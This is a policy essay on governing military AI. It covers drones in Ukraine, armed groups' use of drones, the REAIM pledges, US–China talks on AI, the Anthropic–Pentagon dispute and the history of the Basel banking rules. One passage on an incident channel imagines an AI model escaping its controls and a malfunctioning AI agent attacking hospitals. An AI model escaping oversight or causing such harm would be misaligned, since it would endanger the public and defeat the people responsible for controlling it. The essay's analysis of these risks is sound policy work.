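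A treaty on autonomous weapons without the United States, Russia or China would probably run into this problem sooner than the mine treaty did. Most members of the mine treaty gave up a cheap weapon that they did not need for their defence. Armies increasingly see autonomy as a way to keep drones working when an enemy jams their radio links, and a state near a hostile power would find it hard to give that up. Such a treaty might also affect producers less. Anti-personnel mines have no civilian market, so companies could stop making them without losing other business. The cameras, chips and software that guide an autonomous drone also sell in large numbers to civilians.

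The Red Cross proposal might last longer than a complete ban. A state could give up unpredictable weapons and those that target people while keeping ones that attack tanks, missiles or other drones, so it would be at less of a disadvantage if a rival refused to join. The proposal would also give members a clearer reason to refuse certain sales and joint projects. Allies outside the treaty would still have to decide how to operate alongside members, a problem that members of the mine and cluster munitions treaties already face within NATO.

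## Drones in Ukraine and their spread to armed groups

Drone warfare in Ukraine has developed faster than the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. When the UN General Assembly first voted on these weapons in December 2023, Ukraine was making at most 800,000 drones a year. By November 2026, when the latest Geneva conference ended, both Ukraine and Russia were planning for more than 7 million a year, and software was steering many of the drones through the last part of an attack.

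### From the pilot to the machine

Most of these drones are small aircraft with a camera and an explosive charge. The pilot steers the drone by radio while wearing goggles that show the camera's view, so soldiers call them first-person-view (FPV) drones. *Game of drones* (2025), a study by the Warsaw research institute OSW, explains that Ukraine turned to drones to make up for shortages of artillery shells and air defences, and later of soldiers.

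The radio link is the drones' weak point. Russia placed thousands of jammers along the front, and OSW cites estimates that jamming stopped up to 75% of both sides' drones in 2024. Ukrainian designers responded with software that recognises a target in the camera picture and flies the drone the last few hundred metres after the link fails. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, found that this raised hit rates from 10–20% to 70–80%, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. An army needs an average of almost seven drones per hit at a 15% hit rate, but fewer than two at 75%. The hit rates come from interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, who may remember the successes best, but even half that improvement would matter a great deal.

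Jamming favours autonomy because it lowers the hit rate that software has to beat. Suppose a pilot with a working link hits the target 80% of the time. Without jamming, an army that cares only about hits will switch to targeting software that needs no link if the software hits more than 80% of the time. If the enemy jams three drones in four, the pilot's rate falls to 20%, and software that hits 30% of the time becomes the better choice. Jamming is defensive, but it gives the other side a reason to build something more dangerous, as in the security dilemma. This calculation leaves out the harm from hitting the wrong target, which would justify a higher standard for the software.

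Trench Art, a newsletter on the war, reports that Ukraine fitted this guidance to short-range drones on a large scale in 2025 and to medium-range ones in 2026. The Strategist, an Australian policy journal, describes these medium-range drones attacking Russian supply lines more than 100 kilometres away. When Russia introduced faster, jet-powered drones, Ukraine built faster interceptors and gave them AI guidance too. Russia has its own programme, which Bondar (2026) describes in a CSIS report, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*.

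Armies can get around jamming without autonomy. In 2024 Russia began using drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam and which leaves the pilot in full control. They cost more and carry less explosive, but they helped Russia drive Ukrainian forces out of its Kursk region in 2025. Russia has also been adding cameras and modems to some of its long-range drones so that a person can adjust their course in flight, as Anokhin (2026) notes in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*. Armies will keep a person in control when that works better, and move towards autonomy where a cable cannot reach and a radio signal does not get through.

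Each side also copies the other's organisation. Ukraine created a separate branch of its armed forces for drones in June 2024. That August, Russia founded an elite drone centre, Rubicon, partly in reaction to Ukrainian units, according to FPRI's *Inside Rubicon* (2026). Russia later set up its own drone branch. General Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, estimated in early 2026 that it had 80,000 people and said Russia planned to double it that year, according to Ukrinform.

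### How many drones, and who counted them

Estimates of drone production differ widely, even for one country in one year. Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukrainian companies produce 1.7 mln drones in 2024 against 1,200 in 2022* (2025) gives figures from StateWatch, a Ukrainian research group. Kabachynskyi's *Ukraine now set to produce 4 million drones annually* reports higher numbers for 2022 from the Kyiv School of Economics and Brave1, a Ukrainian defence technology cluster. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026) gives the highest figure for 2023 and the deputy defence minister's plan for 2026. In July 2026 President Zelensky said Ukraine was making 10 million drones a year and aiming for 20 million, according to Struck-Feshchenko's *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (2026).

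Most of the figures for Russia's drones come from Ukraine. President Putin said that the Russian army received about 140,000 drones in 2023 and more than 1.5 million in 2024. For 2025, Ukrainian foreign intelligence reported that Russia planned to produce 2 million FPV drones, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia aims to produce 2 million FPV drones in 2025* (2025). According to OODA Loop's *4.5 Million Drones Is A Lot Of Drones*, *The New York Times* put the target for all drones at 3 to 4 million. The figure for 2026 comes from Syrskyi, as reported in Romanenko's *Russia deploying additional forces to counter Ukrainian UAVs* (2026).

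| Year | Ukraine | Who gave the figure | Russia | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,200 to 5,000 | StateWatch; Kyiv School of Economics and Brave1 | No comparable total | |
| 2023 | 300,000 to 800,000 | Kyiv School of Economics and Brave1; Euromaidan Press | 140,000 received | Putin |
| 2024 | 1.7 to 2.2 million | StateWatch; OSW | 1.5 million received | Putin |
| 2025 | 4 to 4.5 million | Euromaidan Press; OSW (forecast) | 2 to 4 million planned | Ukrainian foreign intelligence (FPV only); *The New York Times* |
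| 2026 | 7 million planned; 10 million a year claimed in July | Deputy defence minister; Zelensky | 7.3 million planned (FPV only) | Ukrainian military intelligence |

Russia's plan for 2026 was 3 million FPV drones more than the year before, according to Ukraine's General Staff (RBC-Ukraine, *Russia plans millions of FPV drones*, 2026). That implies about 4 million in 2025, twice what Ukrainian foreign intelligence had expected. Both governments have reasons to announce large numbers, such as impressing donors, frightening the enemy or justifying a budget. Deliveries are probably a better guide than capacity. Ukraine's defence ministry said in October 2026 that it had received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 (Powers, *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, 2026).

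Long-range drone use is easier to track because each side publishes daily reports on the other's attacks. Russia began launching the Iranian-designed Shahed in September 2022. Ukrainian military intelligence put Russia's orders for drones of this type at about 12,000 in 2024 and more than 100,000 in 2026, according to the Odessa Journal. Anokhin counted 54,538 launches in 2025, about 40% of them decoys. Russia launched 6,421 long-range drones in November 2026, according to *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026).

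Ukraine's campaign grew faster. Kommersant's *В ноябре над Россией сбили 15,8 тыс. дронов* ("Russia shot down 15,800 drones in November", 2026) uses the Russian defence ministry's reports to count more than 122,000 Ukrainian drones reported shot down in the first eleven months of 2026. The daily average rose from 118 early in the year to 537 in November. These are claims of drones destroyed, so they are not directly comparable with counts of Russian launches.

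Syrskyi said in January that Russia was making 404 long-range drones a day and aiming for 1,000, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Ukraine’s top commander says Russia plans big boost in drone production* (2026). Russia had launched only about 166 a day in December, so either it was stockpiling or Syrskyi's figure was too high. By August Ukraine was making about 300 a day and had adopted the same target, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026).

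### What the software decides

There is strong evidence that drones in Ukraine can follow a target that a person has chosen, which is a different task from choosing one. CSIS analyst Kateryna Bondar told Breaking Defense (2025) that a person selects the target and the software then flies the drone for the last 100 to 1,000 metres. "We're very far from killer robots," she said. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* likewise found that the systems typically do not find, select and attack targets on their own.

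Evidence for the second is thinner but growing. OSW reported in October 2025 that Ukraine had begun testing drones that could detect and attack vehicles by themselves, though a person at a command post still decided whether to strike. Dasdan cites the journalist C. J. Chivers, who found no weapon by the end of 2025 that could identify, rank and pursue several kinds of targets without human action. In 2026 a soldier told Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe, that the software detects a target from a kilometre away, before he can see it, and guides the drone to it. Software that spots targets is more autonomous than software that only follows them, though a person may still approve the attack.

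Manufacturers on both sides are experimenting with automatic target recognition. They have an interest in presenting it as finished, and outsiders will find their claims hard to check. A drone working without a data link may also leave no operator's log or video, which investigators would need to determine whether an attack was lawful (Small Wars Journal, 2026).

Most AI-guided drones known to be in use seem to fall outside the Geneva experts' description of autonomous weapons, because a person still chooses the target and when to strike. This may make a rule on autonomous weapons easier to accept, since neither army would have to give up its main way of countering jamming.

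### Sympathy and the making of a norm

Chesterman observes that many governments that worry about autonomous weapons have "quietly tolerated" Ukraine's use of them out of sympathy for its cause. He compares this to NATO's 1999 intervention in Kosovo, which some lawyers defended as "illegal but legitimate". Russia later cited their arguments to justify annexing Crimea and invading Ukraine.

A norm against a weapon depends partly on other states objecting when someone uses it. If they object only when they dislike the user, governments may conclude that a good enough cause excuses the weapon, and most governments at war believe they have one. The comparison with Kosovo is inexact, however, because no treaty bans the autonomous weapons Ukraine uses. Ukraine's defence ministry also says that people keep control of final decisions, which gives its allies a standard to hold it to. The allies' silence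 now is likely to weaken their objections later, when a government they oppose uses the same weapons.

Some of Ukraine's allies now have a direct interest in the technology. In March 2026 Ukraine began allowing partners to train AI models on its battlefield data, and Britain has signed an agreement to use such data to develop drone swarms. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will remove humans from targeting decisions completely. Countries that help to build these systems may be slower to support strict limits on them.

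### Do the drones protect weaker states and civilians?

UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* presents the issue as a balance between ethics and survival. Ukraine has a serious case for using drones. OSW cites Ukrainian military sources who say that about a dozen operators with enough drones can hold several kilometres of front that once needed dozens of soldiers in trenches. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)* also describes uncrewed systems as a way for Ukraine to gain an advantage over a stronger enemy. Russia's rapid copying suggests that each advantage is short-lived, but a series of them may be enough for a country holding off an invasion.

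This also affects how well the war fits the theory of arms races. Dasdan uses it to illustrate competitive pressure but does not assume that both sides would prefer a mutual limit on drones. If a limit would leave Ukraine with too few soldiers against superior artillery, Ukraine would be worse off even if Russia complied fully. In that case, the two countries would not be in a prisoner's dilemma, and better verification would not lead them to agree. They also had not broken an agreement to limit drones, so the war cannot show whether a treaty signed in peacetime would have held.

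The claim that such weapons spare civilians has less support. Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* argues that AI could reduce mistaken identification and pause an attack when civilians appear. But civilian casualties from the air war rose by more than 30% in a year, according to an early 2026 summary by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. The summary also says that in some places Russian drone pilots hunt people as part of their training. ISW's *Russia's quest to intensify the theater-wide battlefield air interdiction campaign* describes "human safari" tactics. In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russian drone attacks on civilians in the Kherson region were crimes against humanity.

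The pilots in Kherson could see whom they were attacking, so a precise weapon and a human operator were not enough to protect civilians. The attacks are weak evidence about software that chooses targets, because people chose the targets in Kherson. An autonomous drone limited to attacking other drones might well be safer for civilians than a piloted one, while one programmed to detect and attack human shapes might be worse.

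### Militias, cartels and terrorist groups

Armed groups have used drones as weapons for about a decade. During the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017, the Islamic State dropped small explosives from drones it had bought on the open market. In 2018, Don Rassler of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point traced the group's purchases to companies in at least seven countries. The group made some of these purchases through front companies its members ran.

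The Houthis, who control much of Yemen, had help from a state. UN investigators reported in 2018 that one of the group's attack drones was almost identical to an Iranian model. In 2020 they reported that intermediaries had also bought engines and electronics in industrialised countries and passed them on to the Houthis. The Houthis have since attacked ships in the Red Sea with drones, and in 2024 one of their drones killed a man in Tel Aviv.

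Criminal groups have also adopted armed drones. Mexico's defence ministry recorded 5 attacks with explosive-carrying drones in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first eight months of 2023, and it has linked many of them to the Jalisco New Generation Cartel. Colombia's army counted more than a hundred drone attacks by armed groups in 2024. Part of the increase may reflect better reporting, but the attacks also killed soldiers and bystanders for the first time.

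In these cases people steered the drones or set their destination before launch, and none of the investigators reported software that chose targets. The closest UN finding came in 2021, when a panel of experts on Libya reported that forces allied with the recognised government had used Turkish drones programmed to attack without a data link. The panel did not establish that the drones had picked their own targets or killed anyone. The Belfer Center expects openly available AI models to make armed groups more dangerous. Armed groups could also learn from the war in Ukraine, where AI guidance spread along the front within about two years.

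### Why missile controls fit badly

The main agreement on exporting large drones is the Missile Technology Control Regime, which seven countries founded in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. It is non-binding and has 35 members. Its strictest rules apply to missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. A typical FPV drone carries a few kilograms over a much shorter distance. Looser rules cover drones that carry less over the same range, which would include the Shahed, but Iran is not a member.

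Lowering the limits would not solve the problem, because small drones use the same motors, batteries, cameras and chips as products for farmers, film-makers and hobbyists. According to OSW, Ukraine alone imported nearly 600,000 light drones from China in 2024. An audit of that trade with a 1% error could miss about 6,000 drones, enough to equip several armed groups. Nuclear inspectors face the same difficulty, but at far fewer sites.

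Suppliers can also hide where the goods are going. Ukrainian foreign intelligence says Chinese companies use shell companies and name changes to send parts to Russia despite export controls. Ukraine also depends on Chinese parts, and many of its drones arrive through Poland and other third countries. Restrictions tight enough to stop a cartel from buying a few hundred drones would probably also hurt Ukraine's army, so its allies have little reason to want them.

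Rival states can agree in principle that terrorists should not have drones. In August 2017 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2370, which urged states to keep weapons from terrorists and condemned the flow of drones and drone parts to them. But enforcement depends on national police and customs officers, and on governments agreeing about whom to stop. Iran, for example, arms the Houthis. In December 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that Ukrainian intelligence had sent about 150 drones and 20 operators to the Syrian rebels who overthrew Assad, an ally of Russia, although the UN still listed the rebels' leading group as a terrorist organisation.

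## Pledges of human control over military AI and the US–China dialogue

Rival governments can agree fairly easily that terrorists should not have armed drones, but they find it harder to accept limits on their own forces. No treaty restricts the military use of AI as a whole, and even the European Union's AI Act exempts systems made only for armed forces. A Belfer Center study describes the existing arrangements as overlapping non-binding frameworks. Spending has moved faster than these agreements, and the study cites estimates that worldwide military spending on AI doubled to $9.2 billion between 2022 and 2023 and will reach $38.8 billion by 2028.

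In an assurance game, such pledges can still help as long as the rivals make the same pledge and mean roughly the same thing by it.

### One declaration and three summits

In February 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a "call to action" that recognised the risks of military AI and encouraged states to write national strategies and share what they learned, but contained no prohibitions.

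At the same summit, the United States presented its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it revised that November. Governments that endorse it promise to check that new systems comply with the law of war and to have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses. They also promise to test systems throughout their service life, train operators not to trust a machine's output too readily, and ensure they can switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly.

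| Text | Governments that endorsed it | Some that did not |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Russia, India, Israel |
| Political Declaration, revised November 2023 | 58 by late 2024 | China, Russia, India |
| REAIM blueprint for action, Seoul, September 2024 | 61, of about 96 at the summit | China, Russia, India |
| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35, of 85 at the summit | United States, China, Russia |

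China endorsed the vaguest of these texts and none of the later ones. The share of attending governments that signed fell from nearly two-thirds in Seoul to about two-fifths in A Coruña, where the United States also did not sign. The A Coruña text listed 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and clear chains of command. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while Russia and China moved quickly.

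That describes some military uses of AI better than others. An army that tests its targeting software is less likely to hit its own troops, whatever its enemy does, so testing is a lighthouse problem in Schelling's sense and a group of allies can do it alone. The benefit of giving up a type of weapon, however, depends on what the enemy does. The Political Declaration consists almost entirely of commitments like testing, and American forces already had similar rules. Its 58 endorsements are therefore weak evidence of restraint, for the reason Downs, Rocke and Barsoom gave about treaties that require little.

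The American refusal in A Coruña also shows how quickly a non-binding commitment can lose its main sponsor. The Belfer Center notes that President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on safe AI in 2025 and made deregulation the preferred route to American dominance. The study expects large differences in practice even among governments that use the same vocabulary. The United States, Britain and India have all adopted principles such as reliability for military AI, while a 2022 Chinese position paper affirmed more general aims, such as keeping systems safe and under control. The study concludes that this "thin stratum of agreement obscures more than it reveals".

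### Who decides to use nuclear weapons

The United States and China have jointly made one much narrower pledge. It grew out of a 2022 promise by the United States, Britain and France to keep people in control of every action critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. The first version of the Political Declaration contained the same promise, but the United States left it out of the revision. In May 2024 an American official, Paul Dean, publicly asked China and Russia to make the same promise.

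Later that month, on 14 May, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their first talks devoted to AI, as Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed the previous November. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese side complained about American restrictions on its technology companies. They issued no joint statement and held no second round under Biden. But when Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments reported the affirmation.

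Neither leader gave up much in the Lima statement, since leaders have little reason to let software decide to start a nuclear war and neither had accused the other of planning to. The statement still offers some reassurance, because a state that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack has a motive to automate its response. The Soviet Union built a system, Perimeter, that would have let a small surviving crew order a launch if the leadership was dead, but Russia took no part in the statement.

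The pledge also covers only the last step, the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system falsely indicated that five American missiles were approaching. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. If the system's output had been more convincing, an officer might have passed the warning on, and human leaders could have acted on it without breaking such a pledge. Neither government has said how far it will let AI shape the warnings and options that reach its leader, and inspectors could not easily find out.

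### A dialogue and an alert channel

Trump and Xi took the subject up again in 2026. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) says their May summit in Beijing made the discussion of AI more pragmatic. In September, during trade consultations in the United States, officials held what China's commerce ministry called the first dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI.

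The two governments' announcements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), nearly match. The White House wrote "SI", for super intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI, and promised the next exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese State Council wrote "AI" and "in November 2026". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed to use the new name. However, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), a bulletin from China's official news agency, Xinhua, used only "AI". The discrepancy is trivial in itself, but it was an early case of one government announcing an agreement that the other's documents do not reflect.

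The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The one-page Chinese statement gave few details. The AI channel was separate, and its chief American advocate was Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. China's foreign ministry was willing to keep talking to Washington but wanted the UN at the centre of any global system, Xinhua reported. On 16 November,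 after the United States had signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries, a ministry spokeswoman objected to "closed and exclusive small circles" (translated from China News Service).

### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day an American rule tightening China's access to advanced AI chips took effect. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports his remarks. The official Chinese account is Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The table compares the two accounts and adds Trump's own position from Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

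| Subject | American side | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Military decisions | The leaders agreed that humans should always be involved (Bessent) | No mention |
| Human control of AI in general | Bessent expected an exchange of methods | Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control |
| Safety risks | Regulation could hamper innovation (Trump) | Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination |
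| The AI dialogue | The meeting would advance it (Bessent, beforehand) | No mention |
| Competition | American companies must keep their lead, and chip limits will stay (Bessent) | No mention |

China's official account therefore does not confirm the agreement that Bessent described. The closest passage is Xi's call for human control, which is about AI in general and which Xinhua presents as his own view. Xinhua does report joint decisions elsewhere in the account, where it says "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship. It also quotes Trump on Taiwan but leaves out what he said about AI. By contrast, both governments reported the pledge on nuclear weapons made in Lima in 2024.

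Xi may have said something privately that Bessent reported fairly. China has favoured human control of AI in general terms for years, and would have little reason to deny it. But Bessent described the agreement in three different ways in one interview. He said first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and finally that no major military operation should start without a human being involved.

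These limits are very different. The broadest would arguably be stricter than the Pentagon's policy, which does not require a person to take part in every decision. The narrowest would allow almost anything, because a president's order to invade would count as human involvement even if drones then chose every target. While Bessent was describing the agreement, diplomats in Geneva were still arguing over whether to negotiate any rule on autonomous weapons.

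The leaders also disagreed openly about what should come next. Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi asked for cooperation on safety. Xi gives up little by asking, since the request does not oblige China to open its laboratories and makes the United States look like the holdout. Trump's position harms American diplomacy but fits his view that the United States is ahead and would lose more from common limits.

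There is no good evidence that the dialogue promised for November took place. The *Beijing Daily* reported that on 8 October a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the first meeting would be and whether senior officials would attend, and the spokeswoman referred the question to another department. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* still described the talks as forthcoming. Neither Xinhua's account of Shenzhen nor Bessent's interview afterwards mentions a session. The leaders' own exchange on AI might count under a loose definition, but it was not the meeting of experts on model testing that Bessent had described. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could put any Shenzhen agreement in writing.

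### What the Cold War channels did

Commentators have compared the AI channel to the hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode a long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments agreed on a direct link in June 1963. It was a teletype line, though it is popularly remembered as a red telephone. They chose written messages because these give translators time and leave less room for a careless phrase. Operators tested the line every hour by sending passages of literature.

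The hotline proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that American aircraft were heading to the area to help the ship. Without the message, Soviet commanders could have seen the aircraft but not known their purpose.

A closer precedent for AI incidents is a lesser-known 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union settled in advance which events would require them to contact each other. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised event that might lead to a nuclear explosion, and of unidentified objects detected by its missile warning systems.

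The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 went further by regulating behaviour, though it did not require either navy to give up ships. American and Soviet warships had spent years shadowing and sometimes colliding with each other. The agreement required captains to keep their distance and give warning of dangerous exercises, and banned them from simulating attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. Naval officers exchanged reports of violations and met every year to review them. Serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 in 1974. Better political relations probably contributed to the fall, but the annual meetings continued after relations worsened again at the end of the 1970s.

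The AI channel is at an early stage by those standards. Berkowitz found no explanation of which incidents would qualify, and EconoTimes notes that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Reporting also poses a new difficulty. In a navy, a captain reports to an admiral, but the first people to notice that an AI model has escaped its controls would probably work for a private company. They would have to tell their own government before it could warn the other, and a full warning might reveal a weakness that the rival could exploit.

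A channel could still help keep one government from mistaking a malicious actor's attack for the work of another. Suppose a cyberattack on American hospitals comes from computers in China. American officials initially see a 20% chance that the Chinese government ordered it and an 80% chance that a criminal group or a malfunctioning AI agent caused it. Suppose also that Beijing would send a warning that the attack was not its own in 90% of cases where that was true and 10% of cases where it was false. Receiving the warning would then lower the American estimate of the chance that Beijing ordered the attack from 20% to about 3%. If Beijing were equally likely to send the warning in both cases, the estimate would stay at 20%.

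With the same numbers, receiving no warning raises the estimated probability of guilt from 20% to 69%. That inference would be a dangerous mistake if Beijing had stayed silent only because no official had the authority to call.

### Unanswered calls

China has often failed to answer American calls during crises. On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter near the island of Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials, who did not return his calls. China held the 24 American crew members for eleven days. The two governments later set up a telephone link between their defence ministries, but when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

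One explanation is that few Chinese officials are allowed to speak to a foreign government before the top leadership has settled its position, so calls can go unanswered while they wait for instructions. Another is that Chinese officials have long suspected that crisis channels make it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate close to China's coast. On that view, some uncertainty about China's response is useful, and answering a call reduces it. China also suspends contacts to show displeasure. In August 2022 it cancelled several sets of military talks after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and the two sides resumed such contacts only after Biden and Xi met in November 2023.

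The strategic objection may be weaker for AI. A warning about a runaway model does not make it easier for American ships to sail near China, and the same fault could harm hospitals and banks in both countries. But the organisational problem would remain, and AI agents may act in minutes. The best remedy in the earlier cases was routine contact. Soviet and American operators exchanged messages every hour even when nothing was wrong, and naval officers met each year whether or not there had been a collision. If Chinese and American technicians did the same, a missed message would be easier to interpret, and the people who received a real warning would know what to do with it.

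### A company's limits and the Pentagon

AI companies, not only states, can also restrain military AI by writing limits into their contracts, although the Belfer Center notes that Google, Meta and OpenAI had all dropped earlier bans on military use. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accepted most military work but excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

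In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that AI contracts allow any lawful use. Anthropic refused to remove its two limits, and Hegseth gave it until 27 February to do so. He threatened to compel it under the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in emergencies, or to declare it a risk to the military's supply chain. When the deadline passed, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation, which the government had reserved mainly for companies with ties to foreign adversaries.

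The Pentagon argued that Congress, the courts and military commanders decide what the armed forces may do, and that a supplier should not have a veto. Officials said they did not intend to conduct illegal surveillance or to remove people from decisions where the law and their own policy required human involvement. They also feared having to ask a company's permission during a crisis, when an ambiguous contract could delay a response to an attack. A democratic argument also supports this position, since voters can replace a government but not the head of a technology company.

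Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without supervision, and that using them this way would endanger soldiers and civilians. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be important for defence, and offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not kept up. Agencies can buy many kinds of personal data without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of someone's life. He added that the two threats contradicted each other, because one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it.

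Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under another law. Both rulings concerned how the government may treat a supplier that says no, and neither decided whether armed forces should use AI in the ways Anthropic had excluded.

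As a test of restraint, the dispute resembles the prisoner's dilemma that Brekelmans described among states. Within hours of the deadline, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. The Pentagon had four suppliers and needed only one to accept its terms. If each had an independent 50% chance of refusing, the chance that all four would refuse was only about 6%. Anthropic's stand may still have been useful. OpenAI said its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, though it accepted the language on lawful uses and relied more on existing law and policy. Public attention to the dispute may have made such assurances harder to leave out.

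A rule that applied to every supplier would remove the advantage of accepting looser terms, but only the government could make such a rule, and the government was also the customer. Nine months after the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons, Bessent presented a promise to China of human involvement as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. Pentagon officials could reply that they had objected to a company setting the limit, not to the limit itself.

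## Financial supervisors and AI

International banking rules also have no legal force between states, yet governments have followed many of them for decades. Officials from central banks and supervisory agencies agree on standards, such as how much capital a bank must have to absorb losses, and each government then writes them into national law. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets the standards for banks. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 group of large economies created in 2009 after the financial crisis, monitors risks to the financial system as a whole. It brings together authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, according to FSB (2026), including the United States, China and Russia.

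### How the Basel rules began and spread

On 26 June 1974 German supervisors closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a Cologne bank that had lost heavily on currency trading. The German banking day was over, but it was still morning in New York. Other banks had already paid Herstatt in marks and never received the dollars they were owed in return. Many of the losses fell on foreign banks, whose own supervisors had no authority over Herstatt.

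By the end of that year, the central bank governors of the main industrial economies had set up the Basel Committee. In 1975 it agreed that no foreign bank should escape supervision and divided the work between a bank's home and host countries. Agreement on capital took much longer. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes mainly from shareholders, who lose money before depositors do. When Mexico could no longer service its debts in 1982, several large American banks had lent more to Latin America than their entire capital. Congress wanted them to hold more capital, but the banks complained that foreign rivals, especially Japanese ones, would then undercut them.

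The United States and Britain broke the deadlock in January 1987 by agreeing on a standard between themselves. Foreign banks needed to operate in New York and London, and they had reason to fear that the two governments would apply the standard to anyone who wanted to do so. Japan and the other members came in before the end of the year. The accord of July 1988 required

capital ≥ 8% of risk-weighted assets

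by the end of 1992. A loan to a company counted in full, a home mortgage at half its value and a rich country's government bonds at zero. A bank with $100 million of each therefore had $150 million of risk-weighted assets and needed $12 million of capital.

Twelve countries negotiated the accord, and more than a hundred eventually adopted it. Countries had seen from Herstatt's collapse that a bank failure in one country could cause losses for banks in others. They also wanted access to the largest markets, and in 1991 the US Congress told the Federal Reserve to turn away foreign banks that lacked proper supervision at home.

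Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors (1998) give less weight to the shared losses, and argue in *Redistributive Cooperation* that American politicians used the accord to pass part of the cost of their own regulation on to Japanese banks. The history partly supports this, since the threat to market access came before the agreement. But Japan also won a concession that let its banks count 45% of the unrealised gains on their shareholdings as capital. Much of that capital disappeared when Japanese share prices collapsed after 1989, so a country could follow the rule and still have weak banks.

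### When other countries copy a financial centre's rules

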